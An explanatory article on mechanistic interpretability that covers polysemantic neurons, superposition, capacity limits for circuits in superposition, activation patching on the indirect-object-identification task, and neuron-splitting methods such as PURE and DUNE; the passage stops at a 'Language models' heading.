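# Polysemantic and parallel circuits: how interpretability methods try to separate them

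## What circuits are and the two ways they overlap

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out how a trained neural network computes its outputs. Developers choose a network's layout and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers the network computes with, and leaves no record of what they do. Researchers therefore work backwards from the trained network. They usually explain it in terms of circuits. A circuit is a set of parts and connections inside the network that together carry out a particular computation.

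Circuits are harder to study because they can overlap in two ways. One component can serve several unrelated computations, and several circuits can run in parallel and contribute to the same output. Identifying each kind of overlap requires different evidence, so it helps to ask separately which circuits use a component and which circuits produce a behaviour.

### The parts of a network

A weight is a number, set in training, that determines how strongly one unit's output affects another unit. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often the ReLU, which keeps positive sums and turns negative ones into zero. The result is the neuron's activation.

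Most current work concerns transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from this vector through a linear projection and adds its own result back. At any depth, the vector is therefore the sum of the original token's vector and everything the earlier layers have added. The paper calls this running sum the residual stream. It carries information between layers but does no processing of its own.

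The model alternates between attention layers and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention layer consists of attention heads, which work in parallel and independently. Each head moves information from the stream at one token to the stream at another. Some of its weights determine which tokens it takes information from, and others determine what information it moves. An MLP layer contains the neurons, typically four for each dimension of the stream, and processes each token's vector separately. A final matrix converts the stream into logits, one score for every token that could come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities.

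A "component" is any part of a network that a researcher treats as a unit: a neuron, an attention head, an MLP layer, a channel in an image model, or a learned substitute for one of these. However, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, concludes that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, because each of these is either too mixed or too coarse.

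### Circuits as pieces of a graph

A network can be seen as a large graph, with components as nodes and their interactions as edges, and a circuit is a piece of that graph. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied the image classifier InceptionV1, using features as nodes and the weights between them as edges. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, usually as a direction in its activations, which is a particular weighted combination of neurons or sometimes a single neuron. In the cases that went well, they could read the computation directly from the weights. For example, the weights from an early curve detector to a later one of the same orientation are positive along the line of the curve and zero or slightly negative around it, while the weights from detectors of the opposite orientation are negative. The later neuron therefore fires when small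 pieces of curve line up in the right way.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) uses a coarser definition, in which a circuit is the subgraph responsible for some behaviour and its nodes are whole components such as attention heads. The paper tests a proposed circuit by switching off the components outside it and measuring what the remainder can still do. In practice, a circuit is a subgraph that reproduces most of the model's performance on a task. Heimersheim and Nanda point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) that researchers typically do not claim to have found the smallest such subgraph. Under this definition, a quite different subgraph could also pass the test.

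### Polysemantic components and superposition

One neuron in InceptionV1, labelled 4e:55, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. When researchers generated images to excite it, they got only cats and cars. An introductory article by AISafety.info argues that if the neuron detected a common property such as "sleekness", these images should sometimes contain a snake or a ferret. A component that responds to several unrelated things, or takes part in computing them, is polysemantic. Attention heads can be polysemantic as well.

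Olah and colleagues also observed InceptionV1 mixing features from one layer to the next. One layer has a clean car detector, a neuron that fires for car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no clean car neuron and instead spreads the car feature over a number of neurons that mostly detect dogs. The researchers called this superposition and suggested that it saves neurons, because later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two seldom appear together.

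*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed the effect in networks small enough to analyse completely. Its model compresses a list of features x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then tries to recover the list as x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a learned matrix and b a learned offset. The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Suppose the model stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, with b at zero. When only the first is present, h is 1, and the readout correctly gives ReLU(1) = 1 for the first feature and ReLU(−1) = 0 for the second. The model also recovers the second feature correctly when only that one is present. When both are present, they cancel, so h is 0 and the model recovers neither. Whether storing both features works better than storing only one depends on how often they occur together.

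Sparsity, meaning how rarely each feature is active, therefore matters. With five features of varying importance and two dimensions, the toy model kept the two most important and dropped the other three as long as the features were dense. When the features were equally important and each was active about 5% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions forming a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions in a pentagon overlap by about 0.31 (the cosine of 72 degrees), so one active feature also produces a weak signal for its neighbours, which is called interference. A slightly negative offset followed by the ReLU removes much of it. Without the nonlinearity, superposition never helps, and a purely linear model does best by keeping as many features as it has dimensions. Elhage and colleagues also got small circuits for computing absolute values to work in superposition, so the idea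 extends from storing more features than neurons to running more circuits than neurons, up to some limit on capacity.

They were cautious about how far this applies to large networks, and that caution is still warranted. Sharkey and colleagues find no satisfactory formal definition of a feature and leave open whether the superposition hypothesis is true or just useful.

Polysemanticity is also easy to confuse with superposition. Researchers observe polysemanticity in a component, and superposition is one explanation for it. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents only two features, a and b, neither of them ever negative. If the activations are 2a + b and a + 2b, both neurons look polysemantic because they respond to both features. But the layer has enough neurons for its features, and they can be recovered exactly. For example, twice the first activation minus the second equals 3a.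 Mixing features can also be useful. A small network can multiply x by y through the identity xy = (x + y)²/4 − (x − y)²/4, and neurons that help to approximate those squares will respond to both large x and large y. In both examples, a change of axes recovers the features. Under superposition no change of axes can do this, because there are more features than axes, so a method for recovering the features has to look for more directions than there are neurons.

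Either kind of overlap makes circuits hard to read. Suppose two neurons each take part in five computations and one weight connects them. That weight multiplies the first neuron's output regardless of which computation the output belongs to. In Olah and colleagues' example, the weight therefore links up to 5 × 5 = 25 pairs of computations. Some pairs may affect what the network does and others may never occur on any actual input, but we can't tell them apart by looking at the weight, because its value is the same for all of them.

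### A test task, and how to intervene

When the weights are unreadable, researchers intervene on the network and watch how the output changes. A popular test task is indirect object identification (IOI), which Wang and colleagues studied in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads. A typical prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the correct continuation is "Mary". The task has a simple solution: collect the names, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the other. The answer is a single token, and researchers can easily vary the names, places and objects without changing the grammar.

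The usual score on IOI is the logit difference, the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John". GPT-2 small averages 3.56 and ranks the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), an audit that still uses the task, reports an accuracy of only 79.7%. The gap probably comes from different definitions of success, since ranking the right name above one other name is easier than ranking it above the entire vocabulary. This literature also often uses two broader measures, loss and KL divergence. Loss is the model's average penalty for giving low probability to the token that comes next, so lower is better. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero only when the two are identical, and it counts any change as a departure, whether the change makes the predictions better or worse.

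Ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output, and methods differ in what they substitute. Zero ablation sets the output to zero. This is crude because later components may rely on the output's average value as a constant, and Wang and colleagues got noisy results from it. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for running such tests on models that score other models' answers, classes zero ablation as out of distribution by construction, meaning it puts the network in a state that ordinary inputs would not produce. Mean ablation substitutes the component's average output over a reference set of inputs, which erases what varies across the set and preserves what stays constant. For IOI, Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, so a head could still signal "a name goes here" but not which name. When they ablated the heads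 outside their proposed circuit this way, the circuit's 26 attention heads kept 87% of the logit difference. They left the MLP layers running throughout, so the circuit describes only the heads. Resampling ablation substitutes the component's output on a different input.

Resampling is one of the two forms of activation patching, in which a researcher copies an activation from one run of the model into another. The researcher uses a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that does not, for instance the same IOI sentence with other names. They save the activations from one prompt, then run the model on the other, overwriting a chosen activation with the saved one, and look at the output. Noising puts the corrupted activation into the clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the component was necessary to maintain it. Denoising puts the clean activation into the corrupted run.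 If the behaviour returns, the component was sufficient to restore it.

One might expect the two directions to give the same answer. Heimersheim and Nanda show why they need not, with a component C that takes its input from A and B:

| What C requires | Noising A alone | Denoising A alone |
|---|---|---|
| Both A and B | Breaks the behaviour | Changes nothing |
| Either A or B | Changes nothing | Restores the behaviour |

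When C requires only one of A and B, noising them one at a time makes both look unnecessary. Real models contain such arrangements. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads take over copying "Mary" when an experimenter knocks out the heads that normally do it.

"Sufficient" also means less here than in ordinary speech. Denoising a single late component can restore the behaviour because that component already contains the results of everything upstream on the clean prompt, so the test does not show that the component could produce the behaviour by itself. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that when patching a set of components changes the output, researchers often call that set "the" mechanism, although the experiment has not shown that the set is necessary or unique. As a practical step, the paper recommends testing in both directions, which supports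 the claim better but does not fully establish it.

Patching is also limited in what it can show about polysemantic components, because it detects only what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda take a prompt about the country Angela Merkel leads and replace her with Joe Biden. The patch locates components that handle the person but misses any that handle the fact that the answer is a country. Similarly, a patch on IOI prompts can show that a head matters for "Mary" without showing what else the head does.

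### Two problems, four components

The second difficulty is parallel circuits, which are two or more circuits that run on the same input and contribute to the same output. They may duplicate each other, each supply part of the answer, or work against one another, as in GPT-2 small, where a few attention heads lower the score of the correct name. In InceptionV1, parallel pathways detect dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right. The pathways stay separate over three layers, each inhibiting the other, and then join in neurons that respond to a dog's head facing either way.

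A method can deal fully with one of these difficulties and not touch the other. Picture four components, A and B in an early layer, C and D in a later one, with three circuits running through them:

- A → C names the indirect object.
- B → D also names the indirect object, and either route is enough.
- A → D closes an open quotation mark.

Suppose a researcher splits A perfectly into a piece that feeds C and a piece that feeds D. This shows which circuits use A, but not that B exists. If the researcher then removes the piece that feeds C, the model still answers "Mary" through B and D, so the piece appears to do nothing. Splitting D as well would reveal the B → D route, but even a complete list of clean pieces wouldn't show how the two routes combine. To find out whether either route is enough or the model needs both, the researcher has to remove them separately and then together.

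A colleague who starts from the behaviour tests the model on IOI prompts. The model still answers "Mary" when either A or B is removed, but fails when both are. The colleague traces each route forward and finds A → C and B → D, which are all the circuits behind "Mary". But none of the prompts contained an open quotation mark, so the link from A to D was never active, and A appears to have only one function. If the colleague deletes A and B to remove the IOI skill, the model also stops closing quotation marks.

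## How many circuits one network can hold

To store a feature, a network needs only a direction that is nearly perpendicular to those of the other features, and the number of such directions grows exponentially with a layer's width. To compute with features, the network must also apply nonlinear functions to them, which only the neurons do. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that a separate circuit for an absolute value would use two ReLUs, one for each sign. Elhage and colleagues' absolute-value networks used fewer ReLUs per absolute value by sharing neurons. The number of circuits that fit into one network depends on how far such sharing can go.

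### Many AND gates in one layer

In *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) used a simple logical operation, AND, as their test case. The network receives m features, each 0 or 1, with at most s of them on at once, and has to compute the AND of every pair. A single ReLU can compute one AND, because ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The obvious solution, one neuron per pair, therefore needs 4,950 neurons for 100 features.

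The construction gives each neuron a random subset of the inputs, all with weight 1, and an offset of −1. The neuron fires whenever at least two features in its subset are on, but its activation doesn't show which ones. To check whether features 3 and 17 are both on, a readout averages all the neurons whose subsets contain both. Suppose there are ten. If 3 and 17 are the only features on, all ten output 1 and the average is 1. If only 3 and 58 are on, the neurons among the ten whose subsets also contain 58 still fire. If there is one such neuron, the readout gives 0.1 when it should give 0. The share of neurons that fire wrongly in this way shrinks as the layer gets wider, roughly as 1/√D, where D is the number of neurons.

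Hänni and colleagues count a feature as computed if a fixed weighted sum of the activations comes within a chosen error of its true value. By this standard, the number of neurons needed grows only as a power of log m when each input has its own axis, and roughly as √m when the inputs are themselves in superposition. The abstract gives a more conservative m^(2/3) for the second case. Errors would compound in a deep network, so Hänni and colleagues add a layer that reduces them after each computing layer. A network of width D can then imitate a logic circuit about D^1.5 gates wide.

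A wide enough layer with random, untrained weights provably lets a readout recover every AND. Reading a feature from a network's activations therefore doesn't show that the network uses it.

### Packing whole circuits into shared neurons

An AND gate is about the smallest circuit there is. A construction known as circuits in superposition, first proposed in 2024 and corrected in 2025, extends the idea to arbitrary small networks. It starts with T small circuits, each an MLP with d neurons per layer, and embeds them in one large MLP of the same depth with D neurons per layer. D is smaller than Td, so there are too few neurons to give every circuit its own. On any one input, only a small number z of the circuits are active. The corrected version works as follows:

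1. Divide each layer of the large network into d groups of D/d neurons. The first neuron of every circuit goes into the first group, the second into the second group, and so on, so that neurons of the same circuit never collide.
2. Within its group, copy each circuit neuron onto S different large neurons. Choose these sets so that any two circuits have at most one large neuron in common in each group.
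3. To read a circuit neuron's value, average its S copies.
4. For each circuit, write down a large weight matrix that reads the circuit's neurons in this way, applies the circuit's own weights and sends the results to the right copies in the next layer. The large network's weight matrix is the sum of all T of these.
5. Reshuffle the assignments at every layer, so that the same circuits don't keep interfering with each other.

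Circuits interfere when they share a neuron. Suppose circuit A is active, circuit B is not, and they have one neuron in common. One of B's S copies then carries A's signal, so B's average is 1/S of that signal when it should be zero. The square of this leak, averaged over all inactive circuits, is about zd/D times the squared signal. This average doesn't depend on S, because extra copies make each leak smaller but also make each circuit share neurons with more of the others. Extra copies do help in the worst case, where one circuit shares neurons with several active ones.

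The leak causes a larger error in the next layer. B's weights remain in the large matrix even when B is inactive, so the network applies them to the leaked signal and writes the result onto B's neurons in the next layer. An active circuit is using some of those neurons. Each contribution is tiny, but almost all of the T circuits are inactive and can contribute. The mean squared error this adds to an active circuit is about T × (zd/D) × (d/D), or zTd²/D². The first layer doesn't have this error because the designer can place the inputs wherever they are needed. Every layer from the second on adds about the same amount, so the total at layer l is about (l − 1)zTd²/D².

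The circuits work only while this total stays well below 1, so T must be small compared with D²/(zd²). D² is the number of weights between two layers of the large network, and d² is the number between two layers of one circuit. Capacity therefore depends on how many weights the large network has relative to each circuit. If each circuit needed its own neurons, the limit would be D/d circuits. For every circuit to work on every input, and not just in the typical case, T must be smaller by another factor of z and a logarithmic factor.

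The 2024 version arrived at much the same capacity through a faulty calculation. Its circuits communicated through a shared residual stream in which each had a random subspace, so each circuit picked up a little noise from every other active circuit. The noise estimate was correct for a single layer, but the calculation of how noise passes from layer to layer was wrong. With this layout, unless something suppresses the noise, it grows by a factor of about √(Td/D) per layer, which is always more than 1 when the circuits together need more neurons than the network has.

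The 2025 version uses the flat part of the ReLU to limit noise. It requires each inactive circuit to output exactly zero when its input is small. A neuron that serves only inactive circuits then stays off as long as the noise is below a threshold. Noise can travel only through neurons that an active circuit has switched on, and these are few because each circuit uses few neurons. The designers tentatively expect the same of any network that computes in superposition over several layers, because a connection that carries signal also carries noise.

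### A worked example and a test

Suppose the large network has 1,000 neurons per layer and holds 557 circuits, each with 4 neurons per layer, and that it stores 6 copies of each circuit neuron. Together the circuits have 2,228 neurons per layer, more than twice as many as the network. Each of the four groups contains 250 of the network's neurons, so each neuron serves about 13 circuits (557 × 6 / 250). A circuit therefore shares neurons with about 74 of the 556 others.

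When one circuit is active, those 74 neighbours each read a sixth of its signal and the rest read nothing. The mean squared leak is 74/556 × 1/36, or about 0.0037, close to the rough formula's d/D = 0.004. The error returning to the active circuit at layer 2 has a mean square of 557 × 0.0037², or about 0.0076, so its typical size is the square root of that, about 9% of the signal. The formula predicts an error of about 17% by layer 5.

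The designers tested their construction at this size by setting the weights by hand. Each circuit rotates a two-dimensional vector of length 1 by its own fixed angle five times, but only when an on-indicator equals 1. Without this condition the circuits would not suppress noise, because a plain rotation turns a small input into an equally small output. At each layer a step function resets the indicator to zero if it is below 0.25. All the circuits process the indicator with the same weights, which violates the original assumption that the weights of different circuits are uncorrelated. The designers therefore had to embed the average weights separately from the differences from that average.

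With one active circuit, the measured errors matched the predictions well at first, then grew much faster than predicted. An error of length 1 is no better than guessing the average. The average error stayed below 1 for four rotations but not for the fifth, where the formula predicts about 0.17. With two or three active circuits, it stayed below 1 for only three rotations. Errors stayed below 1 for all 557 circuits through two rotations when one circuit was active, and through one rotation when two were. With three active, at least one circuit had an error of 1 or more on the first rotation.

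The formula assumes that noise never switches on a neuron that should be off. If it does, the extra neurons let through more noise, which switches on still more neurons. The designers call this a "seizure". With the numbers above, a single active circuit raises a neighbour's on-indicator to 1/6, or 0.17, which the step function removes. But when two circuits are active, about ten inactive circuits are neighbours of both, and their indicators rise to 0.33, which passes the threshold and can start a seizure.

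The test involved very little superposition. Its 557 circuits are only 2.2 times the 250 that the network could have held without any sharing. Each circuit has 16 weights per layer, for a total of 8,912 per layer, less than 1% of the large network's million. One of the designers later said that the theory works when T(d/D)² is below about 0.004. At this width, that means fewer than 250 circuits, which would all fit without superposition. If the threshold also held at a width of 10,000, which is an extrapolation, it would allow 25,000 circuits, compared with 2,500 using separate neurons. *Ping pong computation in superposition* removes the error completely, but only when exactly one circuit is active on each input.

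The designers suspect that language models don't come close to the theoretical limit, because much of what a model memorises is not independent. "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" have the same answer, so the two lookups can share neurons as parts of one general circuit for "Paris", without keeping their outputs apart.

### Whether training finds such solutions

A construction shows what some set of weights could do, but training may never find those weights. Researchers have argued over this mainly through a toy model called "compressed computation", which Braun and colleagues introduced in 2025. In this model, 50 neurons must compute the ReLU of each of 100 sparse inputs. A network that computed 50 of them perfectly and ignored the rest would have an average squared error of 0.0833 per feature (adjusted for how often features are active). The trained network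 had a lower error, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons.

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The model places its 100 inputs along random directions in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. These directions are not quite perpendicular, so reading back each input also picks up a small mixture of the others. Training the neurons in this model is equivalent to training them on the target ReLU(x) + Mx, where the fixed matrix M describes the mixing. The network gained its advantage by fitting the Mx term. The advantage disappeared when Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero and grew, up to a point, as they increased M from zero. A network trained with M and then fine-tuned without it immediately fell back to the naive error, so the advantage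 depended on M still being present, not just on M helping training find a better solution.

Heimersheim, a co-author of that paper, then helped find a version that does seem to compute in superposition. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the residual connection, and M with it, and trained the network on the fourth power of the error rather than its square. The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily relative to small ones. Errors of 1 and 0 on two features have nearly the same total square as errors of 0.7 and 0.7 (1 against 0.98), but about twice the total fourth power (1 against 0.48). Under the squared loss, the network still learned half the features and ignored the others. Under the fourth power, it learned all 100 about equally well, and the naive solution's loss was about 28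 times higher. Every exponent above 2 that they tried had a similar effect.

They also worked out most of the mechanism. Each feature strongly activates its own set of 5 to 7 neurons, called its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. The output layer maps each codeword to the matching feature. When they moved one feature's activation values onto another feature's neurons, the strongest output was always the second feature. Given the codewords, three numbers are enough to build a network with 1.13 times the trained network's loss. A set of codewords designed by hand did about as well (1.12 times), so the assignment of neurons to features hardly matters. This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition. However, the network has only one layer of neurons, and the most damaging noise in the circuits-in-superposition analysis appears from the second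 layer on.

Training doesn't always produce sparse codewords. Newgas (2025), in *Compressed Computation*, trained a network on the AND task with 100 inputs, 3 of them on at a time, and 1,000 neurons. In the solution it found, every neuron contributes to every output. Each neuron reads every input with one of two weights, typically around +0.1 and −0.25. For any chosen pair of inputs, this sorts the neurons into four classes according to the signs of their two weights. With an offset of 0.05, and ignoring the other inputs, the classes respond like this:

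| Inputs that are on | + + | + − | − + | − − | 4 × (first + fourth − second − third) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The last column is the AND of the two inputs. The other inputs add noise, but averaging over the many neurons in each class removes most of it. Using unproven approximations, Newgas estimates that the variance of the remaining noise scales as s²/D, compared with s/√D (ignoring logarithms) for Hänni and colleagues' sparse construction. The dense circuit therefore does better when few inputs are on. Weight decay, a standard training penalty on large weights, also favours the dense circuit. Even when the network had enough neurons to give each AND its own neuron, it did not form separate circuits.

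How much this network has learned to compute is debatable. Newgas got a similar pattern of readouts with the first layer frozen at random values, much as Hänni and colleagues' theorem about random weights would suggest. The dense solution also arose in a single layer with clean inputs. In preliminary runs, one of the circuits-in-superposition designers also saw dense connections in one-layer toy networks, but when she added noise to the inputs, to imitate conditions deeper in a network, each circuit came to use few neurons. If this result holds up, dense and sparse circuits may suit different conditions, and an early layer of a real network could look quite different from a late one.

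Another toy network, trained to recognise valid pairs of first and last names, partly uses a mechanism that researchers had first built by hand, according to *computation in superposition two handcrafted models*. There is less evidence for real language models. Hänni and colleagues mention that small changes to GPT-2 small's activations barely alter its output, as one would expect if the model corrected errors, but they consider this weak evidence.

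### Why independent circuits cannot outnumber weights

A network can hold only a limited number of circuits, whichever solutions training finds. Adler and Shavit, in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (2024), proved the first lower bounds for a broad class of tasks that includes pairwise logical operations. To compute m′ features in superposition, a network needs at least on the order of √(m′ log m′) neurons and m′ log m′ parameters. Storing the same features can take as few as log m′ neurons. Ignoring constant factors, a million features would take roughly 3,700 neurons to compute and 14 to store.

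Hänni and colleagues need only about √m neurons to compute all of the roughly m²/2 pairs of m inputs, while this bound would require about m. This is probably because the two results count different things. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes the lower bounds as applying to families of tasks, where the network has to compute a particular instance, such as a given list of pairs. Its parameters must contain enough information to identify that list. Computing all the pairs is one fixed task with no list to specify, and Hänni and colleagues leave the choice of a pair to readout weights that they don't count as neurons.

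The same reasoning about information also implies a limit on the number of circuits. Suppose T circuits are independent, meaning that knowing some of them doesn't help to describe the others. A description of all T is then T times as long as a description of one. If a network can run all of them, its weights must contain that description, and each weight can hold only a limited number of bits. So if each circuit takes at least one weight's worth of information to describe, there cannot be more circuits than weights. This limit doesn't apply to features, because an activation vector has to describe only the few features present on one input, whereas the weights have to describe every circuit, active or not.

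The argument holds only if each weight has limited usable precision and the circuits are independent. A single number with unlimited decimal places could in principle encode any number of circuits, but a network that has to tolerate noise can't use that much precision. Circuits that share a step can share its weights, so a network may have more nameable abilities than weights. The known constructions need sparse activity to come close to the limit, but the limit applies without it.

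This means that a network contains a finite number of independent circuits, and that its weights may be a better place to look for them than its neurons. In the circuits-in-superposition construction, the large weight matrix is a sum with one term per circuit, so separating the circuits means recovering the terms. The neurons, however, are shared between circuits. In the worked example, removing one neuron takes away a sixth of one neuron's signal from about 13 circuits, which may not visibly harm any of them. Removing one whole circuit means deleting 24 neurons in each layer, which also removes a sixth of the signal from 74 other circuits. In Newgas's dense network, no subset of neurons can be deleted to remove a single AND, because every neuron takes part in every AND.

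## Splitting a neuron by the paths that feed it

Circuits that share a neuron may reach it through different connections. Suppose a neuron in an image network fires for both cats and cars. If fur detectors drive it on cat photos and wheel detectors drive it on car photos, a researcher can sort its activity by source and treat it as two neurons. This is the most direct way to find which circuits use a component, but it works only if the paths are different.

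### One subcircuit per category

The neuron might instead detect a property that cats and cars share, such as sleekness. The same computation would then handle both, so nobody could isolate a part for cats. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022) tested which explanation holds in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs* by trying to extract the two parts separately.

Hamblin and colleagues used AlexNet, an early image classifier trained on ImageNet, a large set of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. AlexNet is a convolutional network, which applies each of its detectors, called filters, at every position in the image. A filter's output is called a channel. A small grid of weights, called a kernel, connects a filter to each channel in the layer below. They first retrained AlexNet with a penalty that pushed many kernels towards zero, which lowered its accuracy by about 3.5 percentage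 points, so their paths come from a network that was sparser than usual.

To find polysemantic filters, they collected the 300 image patches that most activated each filter and recorded how the whole layer responded to each patch. If these responses fell into separate clusters, the rest of the layer distinguished patches that the filter treated alike. One such filter responded to terrier faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines.

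They then scored every kernel upstream of that filter, once for the terriers and once for the cylinders. The score is the kernel's output multiplied by a gradient, which measures how much a small change in that output would change the filter's activation. This estimates how removing the kernel would affect the activation. For each category, they kept the highest-scoring kernels, varying the share kept from 50% down to 0.5%, and deleted the rest without retraining.

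As Hamblin and colleagues deleted more kernels, the terrier subcircuit lost its response to cylinders well before its response to terriers, and the cylinder subcircuit did the reverse. To measure overlap, they took the sparsest version of each subcircuit that still came within 15% of the original activations, and divided the number of kernels found in both by the number found in either. The two subcircuits used much the same kernels in the first layer, which detects simple features such as edges, and diverged in later layers. As a control, they divided the mixed images into two random halves and extracted a subcircuit for each. These overlapped heavily in every layer, so the separation came from the categories, not from pruning on different sets of images. A second filter that responds to monkey faces and written text split the same way.

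However, separate paths don't prove that a filter has unrelated meanings. Hamblin and colleagues also pruned a filter that detects concentric circles, using arcs at two orientations. The resulting subcircuits shared less than 10% of their kernels, although most people would call "circle" a single concept. Pruning can separate the paths, but someone still has to judge whether they compute different things.

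### Clustering what feeds the neuron

Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues (2024), in *PURE*, turned this idea into a procedure that needs no list of categories. They assumed that each feature has its own circuit, and for simplicity looked only at the last step of each circuit, from the layer immediately below:

1. Collect the 100 images that most activate the neuron.
2. For each image, calculate how much every neuron in the layer below contributed, by multiplying its activation by the gradient. This gives one attribution vector per image.
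3. Sort the vectors into k clusters with k-means, a standard algorithm for which the researcher chooses k.
4. Treat each cluster as a "virtual neuron", represented by the cluster's average vector. For a new image, calculate the attribution vector and assign it to the virtual neuron with the nearest average.

Suppose a neuron has two inputs, a fur detector with weight 1 and a wheel detector with weight 2. While the neuron is active, the gradient for each input is that input's weight.

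| Photo | Fur detector | Wheel detector | Attribution vector | Neuron's activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat 1 | 9 | 0.5 | (9, 1) | 10 |
| Cat 2 | 8 | 1 | (8, 2) | 10 |
| Car 1 | 1 | 4.5 | (1, 9) | 10 |
| Car 2 | 2 | 4 | (2, 8) | 10 |

The neuron's activation is 10 on every photo, so only the attribution vectors distinguish cats from cars. Suppose k is 2 and the algorithm starts with the two cats as its cluster centres. Both cars are nearer to cat 2, so they join its group, and the centre of that group moves to about (3.7, 6.3). Cat 2 is now nearer to cat 1 than to this centre, so it switches groups. The centres settle at (8.5, 1.5) for cats and (1.5, 8.5) for cars. PURE then assigns a new photo with the vector (7, 4) to the cat neuron. A photo containing both animals and vehicles, with the vector (9, 9), is equally far from both centres, but PURE must still assign it to one of them.

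Dreyer and colleagues tested PURE on three sizes of ResNet, another family of image classifiers. They cropped each image to the part that had activated the neuron, then used CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, to convert the crops into vectors that are close together when the pictures are similar. A good split should produce small distances within clusters and large distances between them. By this measure, PURE did better than an earlier method that clusters the activations of the neuron's own layer, and almost as well as clustering the crops directly with DINOv2, a strong image model trained without labels. The ranking was the same for every k from 2 to 5. Activations did worse because they reflect everything in the picture. For example, one neuron detected vegetation on the horizon, but its images had dissimilar activations when some contained aeroplanes and others boats.

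In the middle-sized ResNet, only a few hundred of the 2,048 neurons tested separated clearly, including one that responded to printed letters and orcas. The CLIP score is biased toward visual difference. For example, another neuron seemed to detect triangles in both toy windmills and dogs' ears, but CLIP separated the dogs from the windmills.

### Rewriting the network

PURE's virtual neurons are only labels. The network still contains one neuron, so a researcher can't switch off the cat half or generate an image that excites only that half. *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hesse, Fischer and colleagues, 2025) changes the weights so that the split exists in the network itself.

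They began with channels in a ResNet that contributed substantially to at least two classes. A channel might contribute to two similar classes, such as two dog breeds, through the same concept, so they also compared the average attribution vectors of the two classes and called the channel polysemantic if the vectors' cosine similarity was below 0.5. In the toy case, the averages for cats and cars have a similarity of 0.34. One real channel contributed to both "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a similarity of 0.47.

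The method then makes two copies of the channel and deletes from each copy the connections that matter mainly to the other class. Connections that matter to both classes stay in both copies, so adding the copies' outputs would count them twice. Suppose the toy neuron also receives 3 from an edge detector on every photo. On cat 1, the cat copy outputs 9 + 3 = 12 and the car copy outputs 1 + 3 = 4. A third, residual channel contains only the shared connection, and the network subtracts its output, which gives 12 + 4 − 3 = 13, the original neuron's output.

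Across all the channels Hesse and colleagues split, the first copy produced on average 114% of the original activation on images of its own class, while the second produced −9%. On images of the other class, the figures were −21% and 125%. The residual was close to zero. Each pair adds up to slightly more than the 100% that an exact split should give, and the paper doesn't explain why. Hesse and colleagues had tuned each split to maximise this contrast on training images. The test used new images from the same two classes, so it shows that the contrast extends beyond the training images, but not how the copies respond to the other 998 classes.

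*DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) also rewrites the weights, but without class labels or a residual channel. It clusters attribution vectors as PURE does, but with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and infers their number from the data. It then creates one subunit per cluster and divides each incoming weight among the subunits. If an input matters clearly more to one cluster, that cluster's subunit gets the whole weight. If it matters about equally to all of them, each subunit gets an equal share. In the toy case, each subunit gets half of the edge detector's weight, so on cat 1 they output 10.5 and 2.5, which again add up to 13.

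Even a random division of the weights gives subunits that add up to the original exactly, so the exact sum isn't evidence that the split is right. The better evidence is that random divisions scored substantially worse than DUNE's on every measure of how coherent the subunits are. In DINOv2, the images that most activate a unit had an average similarity of 36% for the original units and 65% for the subunits. Bağcı and colleagues also compared learned features, which come from methods that train new units to replace a layer's own, and the best of these reached 57%. Another measure is how well a single concept predicts a unit's activation on new images. The average correlation rose from 0.10 for the original units to 0.34 for the subunits, slightly above the best learned features, but one concept still doesn't explain most of what the subunits do.

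Bağcı and colleagues also intervened on the subunits in an image-captioning model. For each object, such as a cake, they found the subunits that most supported the answer "yes" to "Is there a cake in the image?" and set them to zero. In one setting, this removed the object from 54% of captions and preserved 67% of the other objects mentioned. To remove the object about as often (55%) with the original units, they had to set those units to negative values, which preserved only 41% of the other objects. The subunits are therefore more selective than the original units, though zeroing them still removes a third of the other objects.

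### Language models

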